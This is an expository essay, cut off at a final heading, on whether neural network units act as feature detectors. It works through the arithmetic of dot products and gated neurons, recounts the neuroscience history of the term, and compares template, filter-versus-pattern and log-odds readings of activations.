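# Reading Neural Network Units as Feature Detectors: Activations, Confidence and Dot Products

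## What a unit computes and why it is called a detector

An artificial neural network is made of simple units, each of which turns a list of numbers into a single number. The first units receive the data, such as the brightness of pixels or a code for each piece of text. Later units receive the outputs of earlier ones, and the last units produce the network's answer. Training determines what the units in the middle respond to, by gradually adjusting the network's stored numbers to improve its answers. Because nobody chooses these responses by hand, researchers have to find out afterwards what each unit does.

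People usually interpret a unit by collecting the inputs that give it a large output and saying that it "detects" whatever those inputs share. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a unit that detected the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". People also tend to take a larger output to mean a more confident detection, and to take the sum inside the unit to measure how similar the input is to something the unit stores. Any of these three readings may be true of a particular unit, but none follows from the arithmetic alone.

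### The weighted sum, the bias and the threshold

A unit has a weight vector w, a list with one number for each number in its input x. The unit multiplies each input number by its matching weight and adds up the products to get the dot product w·x. It then adds a stored constant, the bias b, to get the pre-activation, z = w·x + b. A simple function turns z into the unit's output, the activation. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU unit "fires" when its activation is above zero.

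In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) give the example of a unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and no bias. The input (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) gives 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, or about 0.67, which ReLU leaves unchanged. A neighbouring unit with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets about −3.02 from the same input, so ReLU sets its activation to zero.

The dot product also has a geometric form. A vector is an arrow with a direction and a length, and its length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Write |w| and |x| for the norms and θ for the angle between the arrows. Multiplying out the squared distance between their tips gives |w − x|² = |w|² + |x|² − 2 w·x. The law of cosines gives the same distance as |w|² + |x|² − 2|w||x| cos θ. The two can agree only if

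w·x = |w| |x| cos θ.

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Because w is fixed after training, the result depends only on the input's length and its angle to w.

Take a ReLU unit with w = (3, 4), whose norm is 5, and a bias of −10.

| Input x | Norm of x | Cosine with w | w·x | Pre-activation | Activation |
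|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1.2) | 1.5 | 1 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | 1 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (6, 0) | 6 | 0.6 | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| (2, 3) | 3.61 | 0.998 | 18 | 8 | 8 |

The input (1.5, 2) points exactly along w and gives 2.5, but the input (6, 0) points 53 degrees away from w and gives 8, because it is longer. The last two rows show that an activation of 8 can come from an input almost perfectly aligned with w or from a long input well off to one side, so the activation alone is not enough to tell which.

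The bias sets a threshold. This unit fires only when w·x exceeds 10, or equivalently when |x| cos θ, the length of the input's projection onto w, exceeds 10/5 = 2. The input (0.9, 1.2) points in exactly the same direction as w, but its length is only 1.5, so the unit doesn't fire. If the bias were zero, every input within 90 degrees of w would fire the unit, and the input's length would affect only how strongly it fired. Some language models, such as OLMo, have no biases. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this difference is smaller than it looks, because a network can do without biases if one entry of its input always equals 1. The weight on that entry then acts as the bias.

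### Neurons in a language model

Current language models are transformers, which carry one long vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Some layers move information between tokens. The others, called multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs, work on one token at a time, and their hidden units are called the model's neurons. An MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

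A normalisation layer comes before each MLP. In the standard design that *nGPT* (2024) describes, this layer is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Every input then has the same norm, apart from a learned rescaling of individual entries, which makes the dot product closer to a cosine.

Each neuron in the original transformer worked like the unit with weights (3, 4). Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, writes the feed-forward layer as max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. Each column of W₁ holds one neuron's input weights, and the matching row of W₂ is that neuron's output vector. The neuron multiplies this vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

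Shazeer's own proposal was to give each neuron a second set of input weights. In the version that caught on, SwiGLU, the activation is a product:

activation = SiLU(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z).

SiLU is a smoothed ReLU. It is nearly z for large positive z and nearly zero for large negative z, but just below zero it dips to about −0.28. The first factor, SiLU of the gate's dot product, acts as a gate by scaling the second, w_in·x. If the gate's dot product is 4, SiLU of it is about 3.93, so the activation is about 7.9 when w_in·x is 2 and about −7.9 when w_in·x is −2. If the gate's dot product is −1 and w_in·x is −3, both factors are negative and the activation is a small positive number, about 0.8.

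The case for this design was empirical. Shazeer trained versions of the same model with equal numbers of parameters, reducing the SwiGLU layer from 3,072 hidden units to 2,048 to offset its extra weights. After 524,288 training steps, log-perplexity, a measure of error, was 1.677 on held-out text with ReLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Llama, Qwen and Mistral models all use SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma uses a close variant. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (June 2026) still treats the fixed SiLU gate as the norm.

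SiLU has no upper bound, so a gated neuron's activation cannot be a probability as it stands. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing the gate's response to large positive inputs made trained SwiGLU models worse. But models trained from the start with a gate that falls again at high values learned about as well, so networks don't need the unbounded response to learn, even though they come to depend on it when trained with it.

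Negative activations matter more for the word "detects". A ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or positive, and zero is easy to read as "no feature here". A gated neuron with an activation of −7.9 subtracts 7.9 times its output vector from the residual stream. The sign is partly a convention. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, note that flipping the signs of both w_in and the output vector reverses the sign of every activation but leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. Cammarata therefore treats the two signs as separate poles, each with its own function. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exert most of their influence at the two extremes, above the 97th percentile of activation and below the 3rd.

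A gated neuron also has two directions to detect. In Gerstner and Schütze's example, the gate responds when a verb is likely to come next, and the input weights respond to the word "review" as a candidate. They count a direction as present when its dot product with the normalised stream is well above zero, which they describe as the stream pointing at least roughly that way. The input (6, 0) shows how much this description and the definition can disagree when lengths vary. Normalisation reduces the disagreement.

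### Where the term came from

Researchers called such things detectors before these networks existed. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while using a magnet to move small objects around the inside of an aluminium hemisphere. Earlier work had mostly used spots of light, but this group tried things a frog might eat or flee from and various geometrical shapes. They found four main kinds of fibre, which responded to sharp contrast, the curved edge of a dark object, moving edges and dimming.

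The second kind, the convexity detectors, made the paper famous. Such a fibre fired when a small dark object entered its patch of the visual field, and kept firing if the object stopped there. It did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. It responded vigorously when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". Barlow, who had worked on the same cells, later recalled in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* that at first neither he nor his colleague Keffer Hartline believed much of this.

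Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, applied the approach to the brain. The cells they recorded from did not respond to spots of light, but one day in 1958 a cell "went off like a machine gun" as they inserted a slide with a black dot into the projector (Hubel, quoted in *The life of the cortical column*). The cell was responding to the edge of the slide rather than the dot, because these cells responded to lines at particular angles.

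The cells that Hubel and Wiesel called simple cells compute something close to what a unit computes. Each has regions where light excites it and regions where light inhibits it. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative* summarises Hubel and Wiesel's criteria, which say that the cell adds up the two effects roughly linearly, as in a weighted sum with positive and negative weights. The two effects also balance under even lighting, just as a dot product is zero when the weights sum to zero and every input entry is equal.

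Barlow called the general principle selective summation and observed that it had to do two jobs, requiring all parts of a pattern to be present and accepting any of several alternatives. A unit's bias can determine which job it does. With two on-or-off inputs and weights of 1, a bias of −1.5 makes the unit fire only when both inputs are on, while −0.5 makes it fire when either is. Barlow thought the hard part of recognition was not responding to stimuli that share some of the pattern's parts.

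### Three claims in one word

"This unit detects F" can mean that the unit fires on F and little else (selectivity), that it fires on most cases of F (coverage), or that the network uses its firing as a sign of F, so that later processing depends on it (use). By the 1970s, neuroscientists tended to use "feature detector" in the last sense. Mollon (1977), in *The Feature Detector*, wrote of neurons "apparently designed to detect" features that matter to the animal or help it to identify objects.

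The frog's convexity detector shows why the claims need separating. It is not fully selective for bugs, because the corner of a large dark square also makes it fire. Its coverage is incomplete, because it barely responds to objects lighter than their background. Lettvin and colleagues traced the fibres to orderly layers in the frog's brain, and they knew that a frog will leap at almost any insect-sized thing that moves like an insect. This makes it plausible that the frog uses these fibres to hunt, but showing it would take an intervention, such as silencing the fibres and checking whether the frog still struck.

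A unit can also cover a feature F well without being selective for it. Suppose it fires on 90% of the tokens that have F and on 1% of those that do not. If one token in a thousand has F, only about 8% of the unit's firings will be on tokens that have F.

In artificial networks, researchers can run the intervention. Feucht and Bau describe work by Bau and colleagues on a network that classifies photographs of scenes. Bau and colleagues took the image regions where a unit's activation was in its top 1% and compared them with regions labelled "snow", "head" and so on. Their score divides the area where the two regions overlap by the total area they cover, so it is lower if the unit fires outside the labelled region (poor selectivity) or misses part of it (poor coverage). They then switched units off. Without the "snow" unit, the network's accuracy on ski resorts fell by 9 to 10%, which is evidence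 that the network used the unit.

The inputs that activate a neuron can also look quite different from its effect on the network's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John", whether the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron does this when its activation is negative, which subtracts its output vector. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. An outside observer can also use a neuron as a detector, whatever the network does with it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by the same researchers, selects neurons to flag harmful text. These generally did better than keyword search and usually worse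 than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The results concern the neurons' selectivity and coverage, and do not show how the network uses the neurons.

There are four competing views of what an activation means. On the template view, a unit compares its input with a stored pattern, and the activation measures how well they match. On the evidence view, which Barlow proposed for sensory neurons in 1969, the activation measures how strongly the input supports the conclusion that a feature is present. On the amount view, which Lettvin and colleagues held of the fibres they studied, a larger activation means more of the feature. The contribution view defines a unit by what its activation adds to the computation that follows.

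## The view that a unit compares its input with a template

On the template view, a unit's weight vector is a copy of the thing the unit detects. A template for the letter T would have positive weights where the ink should be and negative weights where the paper should be blank. Ink raises the total where the weights are positive and lowers it where they are negative, so a T scores higher than an L with the same amount of ink. The mathematical case for the view depends on which inputs activate a unit most strongly and which weights detect a pattern best.

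### Maximal inputs and the matched filter

The dot product w·x equals |w||x| cos θ, and a cosine is never above 1, so w·x is never above |w||x| (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Among inputs of a given norm, the one that points exactly along w therefore excites the unit most. For example, if w = (3, 4) and inputs have norm 1, the input (0.6, 0.8), which points along w, gives 5, while (0, 1) gives 4 and (1, 0) gives 3. When all inputs have the same norm, ranking them by dot product is the same as ranking them by closeness to w. The normalisation layers in language models give inputs roughly the same norm.

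None of this explains why training would give a unit weights that match a pattern in the first place. The matched filter, a standard result in signal detection, explains it for one kind of noise. Suppose the input is x = s a + n, where a is a known pattern, s is its strength and n is noise. The noise in each entry has the same variance σ² and is uncorrelated with the noise in the others. The unit's dot product is then

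w·x = s (w·a) + w·n.

The first term is signal and the second is noise. Each entry's noise has variance σ² before weighting and w_i²σ² after it. Because the entries are uncorrelated, these variances add up to σ²|w|². Dividing the squared signal by the noise variance gives

s²(w·a)² / (σ²|w|²) = s²|a|² cos²θ / σ²,

where θ is now the angle between w and a. The length of w has cancelled out, and only its direction matters. The ratio is largest when w points along a (or directly against it, which only flips the sign). With a = (3, 4) and s = σ = 1, weights along a give a ratio of 25, while the weights (1, 0) give 9. In this kind of noise the best linear detector of a pattern is the pattern itself, so training that rewards accurate detection should push a unit's weights towards a template.

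### Templates in image models

Feature visualisation applies the Cauchy–Schwarz argument to units deep inside a network. Researchers start from random noise, calculate which pixel changes would raise the unit's activation, adjust the pixels slightly in that direction and repeat. For a unit that acts directly on pixels, with the image's norm held fixed, the process ends at a picture of w. A deeper unit has no weight vector over pixels, but the process still produces an image. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and Schubert (2017) called such images "idealized examples" of what a network detects. They also warned that optimisation usually gives only one extreme example, which may show only one facet of what the unit responds to.

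Curve detectors are the best-studied case. For *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying ten units in one early layer of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Images generated to maximise any one unit's activation showed curves, even when the procedure also rewarded variety among the images. Each unit responded most strongly to curves at a particular angle, and together the units covered nearly the full circle of angles.

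Cammarata then labelled more than 800 photographs by hand for one of the units, without seeing its activations. Images with a clear curve at the unit's preferred angle mostly produced high activations, and flatter or slightly rotated curves produced lower ones. The most negative pre-activations came from curves turned more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle. We would expect this gradual decline if the unit compares its input with a template. Clear curves are rare in photographs and most of the unit's firings were weak, but images labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its total activation.

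Photographs rarely isolate one property, so the group also drew artificial curves and varied their radius and orientation. The best of these drove the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Two straight lines meeting at an angle partially excited the unit when one line matched the curve's tangent, and rounding the corner excited it more. Changing colour or brightness made little difference, which rules out a template made of pixels, because swapping light and dark would reverse the sign of a dot product with pixels. If the unit has a template, it applies to the outputs of earlier units.

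The weights support that version. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the five-by-five grid of weights that connects a simpler curve detector to a later one with the same orientation, and reports strong positive weights laid out in the shape of the curve. The group also built curve detectors by setting every weight by hand, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that these approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the group understood the main part of the computation, though *Zoom In* also notes many smaller weights whose role they did not know.

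Two findings fit this view less well. Barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations, so the activation is a poor measure of visible similarity. The images from feature visualisation also contained small lines at right angles to the curve, which Cammarata and colleagues called "combing". They had no settled explanation, but suggested that combing may be a side effect of how the network builds curve detectors from earlier units. If so, the image that most activates the unit contains something that is not part of the feature.

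### Keys and text patterns in language models

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) applied the template view to language models. A key–value memory stores pairs of vectors. It takes the dot product of a query with every key and returns a sum of the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. An MLP layer has almost the same form, with each neuron's input weights as a key and its output vector as the value. Unlike a standard neural memory, an MLP layer doesn't make the matching weights sum to 1, so how strongly one neuron fires doesn't affect the others in the layer.

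The group sampled 160 keys, ten from each layer of a 16-layer model. For each key, they took every opening fragment of every sentence in the training data and kept the 25 with the highest dot product. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 and found at least one for every key. One key in the first layer responded to fragments ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. Between 65% and 80% of the fragments fitted some pattern. The patterns mostly concerned exact words in the lower layers and meaning in the upper layers. Deleting the last word of a fragment weakened the response less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

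The students identified an average of 3.6 patterns per key, more than a single template would suggest. They also saw only the top 25 examples for each key. An ordinary input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, so most activations were unlike those extreme cases. The method identified each key by the texts that activate it, which does not establish whether the key vector itself resembles those texts' internal representations.

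Later researchers mostly turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), second networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in five language models. One test measured how well a classifier could predict properties such as a text's sentiment from the activations. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier scored 0.876 with neurons and 0.879 with SAE features. But it scored 0.837 with neurons from a copy of the model with random weights, so little of the score can be attributed to what the model learned. People who inspected both by hand found recognisable concepts almost as easily among the neurons as among the SAE features. These results make the key–value reading more credible as a way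 of labelling neurons, but they concern activations rather than weights.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) tested the weights more directly in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. Their method, ROTATE, multiplies a neuron's weight vector by the model's output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, without running the model on text. It then looks for nearby directions whose scores are extreme for a few tokens and close to zero for the rest. After finding one such direction, or "channel", it hides the tokens responsible and searches again, 50 times in all. Together the channels reconstruct the original weight vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

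To check the channels, the researchers asked a language model to write texts that matched a channel's description and texts that did not. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more. Depending on the model and layer, 46% to 71% of channels passed, against 33% to 49% for SAE features chosen to match the same weights and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Removing a channel from the weights also sharply reduced the neuron's activation on inputs assigned to that channel and barely changed it on others. Part of that result follows mathematically, because the researchers assigned each input to the channel with which it had the largest dot product, and removing a channel subtracts an amount proportional to that dot product.

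Descriptions built from the channels did best on moderately activating texts. For texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, an AI judge preferred them 63% to 69% of the time over descriptions from a leading method based on activating examples. On the texts that activated the neuron most, ROTATE nearly tied with another method that combined activating examples with the neuron's weights. So a neuron's weights carry readable information about what will activate it, including inputs that a search for the most extreme examples would miss.

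ROTATE produces dozens of channels per weight vector, but this fits the template view if the weight vector w is a sum of several templates. Dot products distribute over addition, so w·x is then the sum of the input's matches with each template. However, we can no longer tell from the total which template matched, or whether several matched weakly.

### Why the best weights can differ from the pattern

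The matched filter assumed noise that is uncorrelated and equally strong in every entry. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that the template view can fail badly without that assumption. The paper was aimed at researchers who train classifiers on brain recordings and then treat large weights as a map of where the brain activity is. Suppose one sensor picks up brain activity plus a heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the brain activity is to subtract the second reading from the first, with weights (1, −1). The second sensor gets as large a weight as the first, although it records no brain activity.

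They call the weight vector that best extracts a signal the filter, and the vector by which the signal shows up in the data the pattern. Their main example has two classes of input and two channels, x₁ and x₂. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the pattern that separates the classes is (1, 0), and the second channel has the same mean in both. Within each class the noise has the covariance matrix

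Σ = [[1.02, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]].

The diagonal entries are the noise variances of the two channels. The negative off-diagonal entry means that when noise pushes one channel up, it tends to push the other down.

To find the best weights, set the first weight to 1 and call the second one v. The unit computes x₁ + v x₂. The class means of this quantity are 1.5 and −1.5 whatever v is, so the only thing v can change is the noise, whose variance is

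1.02 − 0.60v + 0.15v².

This is smallest where its slope, −0.60 + 0.30v, is zero, which gives v = 2. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2). The second channel gets twice the weight of the first, even though it has no class information of its own, because its reading reveals part of the noise in the first channel, which has all the class information.

| Weights | Distance between class means | Noise variance | Correlation with class |
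|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the pattern | 3 | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| (1, 2), the best filter | 3 | 0.42 | 0.92 |

The correlations are those that Haufe and colleagues report from simulated data. The 0.04 is sampling error around a true value of zero.

Cauchy–Schwarz still identifies the input of a given norm that excites this unit most, but that input no longer matches the mean of the class the unit detects. Among inputs of norm 1.5, the unit responds most to about (0.67, 1.34), which gives 3.35. The class mean, (1.5, 0), has the same norm but gives only 1.5. Anyone who took the maximising input for a picture of the class would wrongly conclude that the class depends mainly on the second channel.

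Multiplying the filter by the covariance of the data recovers the pattern. The full data vary more than the noise does, because the two classes have different means. That adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of the first channel, so

[[3.27, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]] × (1, 2) = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0),

which is proportional to (1, 0). The multiplication works because each entry of the product is the covariance between one channel and the unit's output. Here the output does not covary with the second channel at all, even though that channel has the larger weight. For a single linear unit, the general rule is that the pattern equals the data covariance times the weights, divided by the variance of the output.

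Under this rule, the template view is right only if multiplying w by the covariance leaves its direction unchanged, so that filter and pattern point the same way. This holds for every w when the entries of the input are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is the matched-filter case. Haufe and colleagues thought brain recordings hardly ever meet this condition. Methods that use no data, such as ROTATE, cannot correct for the covariance, so some of what they find in a neuron's weights may be there to cancel other parts of the input.

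### The same test in a deep network

Units in a deep network are not linear classifiers of brain recordings, and their inputs might be arranged so that the problem disappears. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, checked this in VGG-16, an image classifier. They began with a small example like the heartbeat one, where the signal runs along (1, 0), a distracting influence (the distractor) runs along (1, 1), and the best weights are (1, −1). In two dimensions, the distractor alone fixes the direction of the weights. They have to stay at right angles to it, so they turn when it turns, whereas a change in the signal's direction only requires rescaling them or flipping their sign.

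For each neuron in VGG-16, the researchers removed the part of the input that a candidate direction marked as signal, then measured how well a linear readout of the remainder could predict the neuron's output. If the candidate is the true pattern, the remainder should predict nothing. The neuron's own weights did fairly well as candidates in the first layer, where they apparently resemble the patterns, but little better than random directions in higher layers. Patterns estimated from the covariance between input and output, as in Haufe's rule, did much better throughout, although the final layers needed separate patterns for positive and negative pre-activations.

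The comparison favours the estimated patterns, because the researchers derived them from the same criterion. It is also a harsh test of the weights. The readout can amplify a faint trace of the output, so a poor score does not prove that the weights and the pattern point in unrelated directions. Still, the poor score is hard to reconcile with reading weights as pictures beyond the first layer. The curve detectors are a partial exception, since their largest weights trace a curve, but any cancelling could lie in the many small weights that nobody has explained.

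### Measuring distance instead of likeness

Oursland (2024), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance*, challenged a different part of the view, the assumption that a large value marks a good match. Dividing a unit's pre-activation by |w| gives the input's signed distance from the unit's boundary, where the pre-activation is zero. For the unit with w = (3, 4) and bias −10, the boundary is a line and |w| is 5. The input (1.5, 2) has a pre-activation of 2.5 and lies 0.5 beyond the line, and (0.9, 1.2) has −2.5 and lies 0.5 short of it. Oursland proposed that the boundary runs through the middle of a cluster of similar inputs, so that values near zero mark the best examples.

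This view is mathematically sound for a unit that outputs the absolute value of its pre-activation. Suppose a cluster has mean μ and variance λ along a direction u of norm 1. An input x then lies |u·(x − μ)| / √λ standard deviations from the mean along u. Setting w = u/√λ and b = −u·μ/√λ turns this into |w·x + b|, which is one component of the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a point lies from a cluster given the cluster's shape. But an output of zero means only that the input lies somewhere on a flat boundary that passes through the mean and extends far outside the cluster, so identifying the prototype μ itself takes several units together.

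Oursland then looked for evidence in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits (*Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, 2024). Multiplying all the hidden units' pre-activations by a factor from 0.1 to 2 left accuracy almost unchanged, and so did capping them at half their maximum. Shifting them was far more damaging. The ReLU networks kept their accuracy only for shifts between −3% and +2% of each unit's range, and the absolute-value networks only for shifts within 1% either way. Oursland took this to mean that the networks rely on distances from the boundary rather than on large values.

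The scaling result cannot support that conclusion. Multiplying every hidden activation by the same factor multiplies their contributions to all ten digit scores by that factor, so the highest score usually stays the highest whatever the activations mean. The shift results are also inconclusive, because shifting every activation at once would also harm a network that relied on large values. Capping the activations is a better test, and it suggests that differences among very large activations mattered little for this task. Oursland conceded that the experiments could not disprove the usual reading, partly because nobody has defined it precisely enough.

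The follow-up, *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (Oursland, 2025), forced the output units to use one scheme or the other. ReLU networks averaged only 56% accuracy when the correct answer had to be the largest output, against 96% when it had to be the smallest. But a third of the output units in the failing networks had stopped firing. This is a common fault in ReLU training, and it could explain the low accuracy even if the networks had no preference for distances. With absolute-value units, accuracy was 96% when the correct answer had to be the largest output and 92% when it had to be the smallest. Oursland concluded that networks can adopt either scheme, but still maintained that ReLU networks lean towards distances.

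Hidden units are often inactive, which also counts against a general reading of their outputs as distances from a template. The curve detector that Cammarata studied by hand outputs zero in 89% of cases, and under the distance reading all of these would be perfect examples of its feature. Oursland had noticed the same difficulty for output layers. The proposal does show that the meaning of a small value depends on later layers, which can reverse the scale by using negative weights.

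The template view holds for some units, mainly those in first layers and those whose inputs are nearly uncorrelated. Other units may still have a template, but researchers have to estimate it from data, for example with Haufe's rule, instead of taking it directly from the weights. The activation of such a unit measures something other than plain resemblance to the template. In Haufe's example, the unit gives less weight to anything the noise could have produced, and with suitable scaling its output is the log-odds that the input belongs to the first class.

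## The view that an activation is evidence that a feature is present

Log-odds are the modern form of the measure of certainty that Barlow proposed for sensory cells in 1969. The log-odds of a feature are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it is present to the probability that it is absent. They are zero when presence and absence are equally likely and positive when presence is more likely. An activation that represents log-odds depends on how well the input fits the feature and how badly it fits the alternative.

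### Barlow's certainty signal

Barlow imagined coming to a swing door in his darkened house and having to decide whether to put out a hand or walk straight on. The decision depends on what he sees, how likely the door was to be closed before he looked, and how bad each mistake would be. The eyes supply only the first of these, and he argued that they should supply it as the probability of seeing this pattern of light if the door were closed. Unlike a light level, that probability can be combined directly with the other two factors. He therefore asked whether a single cell signals "the degree of certainty that the trigger feature is present", where the trigger feature is whatever makes the cell fire.

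He took his measure of certainty from statistics. For a cell that responds to brightening, his null hypothesis was that the light had not increased. He calculated the probability p of the observed photon count under that hypothesis and used −log p as the certainty. He admitted that the logarithm was an arbitrary choice, but it lets a neuron combine the probabilities of independent events by adding their logarithms instead of multiplying the probabilities.

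Suppose a cell has adapted to an average of 100 photons and then receives 120. Photon counts vary randomly, and the chance p of getting 120 or more if the light hasn't changed is about 0.028, so −log₁₀ p is about 1.5. If the cell has adapted to 1,000 photons and receives 1,200, p is about 5 in 10 billion and −log₁₀ p is about 9.3. The same 20% increase is much stronger evidence in bright light because random variation is proportionally smaller there.

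Barlow compared curves calculated in this way with recordings he and Levick had made from the cat's retina. They let each of two cells adapt to a steady light, changed the brightness of a central spot for 1.28 seconds, and counted the extra impulses. One cell fired more when the spot brightened and the other when it dimmed, each in proportion to the change from the adapted level, roughly as the calculation predicted. But the real cells levelled off at about 100 impulses per second, while −log p keeps rising. This limit matters little for a decision based on one cell, since odds of a billion to one and a trillion to one call for the same action. It matters more if a later cell has to weigh this evidence against strong evidence from elsewhere. Barlow compared the curves by eye and claimed only that graded responses "may" signal certainty.

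A more basic problem is that −log p depends on only one hypothesis. An input that is very improbable if the feature is absent can be even more improbable if the feature is present. The input is then evidence that the feature is absent.

Three years later, in *Single Units and Sensation*, Barlow turned the suggestion into the last of five "speculative dogmas", which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* lists. It holds that a high firing rate "corresponds to high certainty that the trigger feature is present". The neurons in question are those of the fourth dogma, a small number of active high-level cells that each represent a pattern of events about as complex as a word can name. The vision scientist David Marr objected to the first dogma, which holds that describing how single cells fire and influence one another is enough to understand the nervous system. Marr agreed that nothing else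 in the brain observes the cells' activity, but thought this dogma left out the purpose of the computation. His objection also affects the fifth dogma, because a firing rate can measure certainty only relative to some pair of hypotheses, and a description of the cell alone does not specify which pair.

### From certainty to a weighted sum

Comparing two hypotheses leads directly to the arithmetic of an artificial unit. Write F for the feature's presence. Bayes' rule, in logarithms, is

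log [P(F|x) / P(not F|x)] = log [p(x|F) / p(x|not F)] + log [P(F) / P(not F)].

The first term on the right is the evidence from the input x, and the second is the prior, which records how common the feature is. Suppose inputs with the feature follow a Gaussian distribution around a mean μ₁, inputs without it follow one around μ₀, and both have the same covariance matrix Σ. The logarithm of each density is −½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) plus a constant that is the same for both. When we subtract one from the other, the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x cancels, which leaves

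log-odds = w·x + b,

where w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) and b = −½(μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀) + log [P(F) / P(not F)].

This is a unit's pre-activation. In Haufe's example, the formula gives weights proportional to (1, 2), the best filter. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns log-odds z into a probability.

The inputs need not be Gaussian. The lecture slides *Why does it work?* (2017) derive the same form for naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each cue as independent of the others once we know whether the feature is present. If a cue is on in 80% of cases with the feature and 20% of cases without it, seeing the cue on multiplies the odds by 4, which adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the log-odds. Seeing the cue off subtracts the same amount. The unit adds up the contributions from all its cues.

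In a simple example, the pattern is m = (2, 1). Inputs with the feature scatter around m and inputs without it scatter around the origin, with noise of variance 1 in each entry. The feature is present half the time. The formula then gives w = m and b = −|m|²/2 = −2.5, so the log-odds are m·x − 2.5.

| Input x | Cosine with m | Distance from m | Log-odds | Probability of feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
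| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| (4, 2) | 1 | 2.24 | 7.5 | 0.999 |
| (0, 5) | 0.45 | 4.47 | 2.5 | 0.92 |

The first three inputs all point exactly along m, but their probabilities range from 50% to nearly 100%, so evidence is not the same as cosine similarity. It is not the same as closeness to m either. The input (4, 2) is some distance from m but gives a higher probability than m itself. The input (0, 5) is twice as far from m as (4, 2) and points in quite a different direction, but gives exactly the same probability as m.

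The reason is that the log-odds depend on two distances. In this example they equal ½(|x|² − |x − m|²), where |x| is the input's distance from the centre of the inputs without the feature and |x − m| is its distance from m. The input (4, 2) is 2.24 from m and 4.47 from the origin, so it would be rather unusual for an input with the feature but extremely unusual for one without it.

The prior affects only the bias. If one input in a thousand had the feature, the weights would still be (2, 1), but the bias would fall by about 6.9, to −9.4. The perfect example, m, would then have only a 1.2% chance of having the feature, while (4, 2) would have a 64% chance. Barlow wanted to leave the prior to a later stage. An artificial unit can include it in the bias, so units with the same weights can have very different thresholds depending on how rare the feature was in training.

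### Testing the view on single neurons

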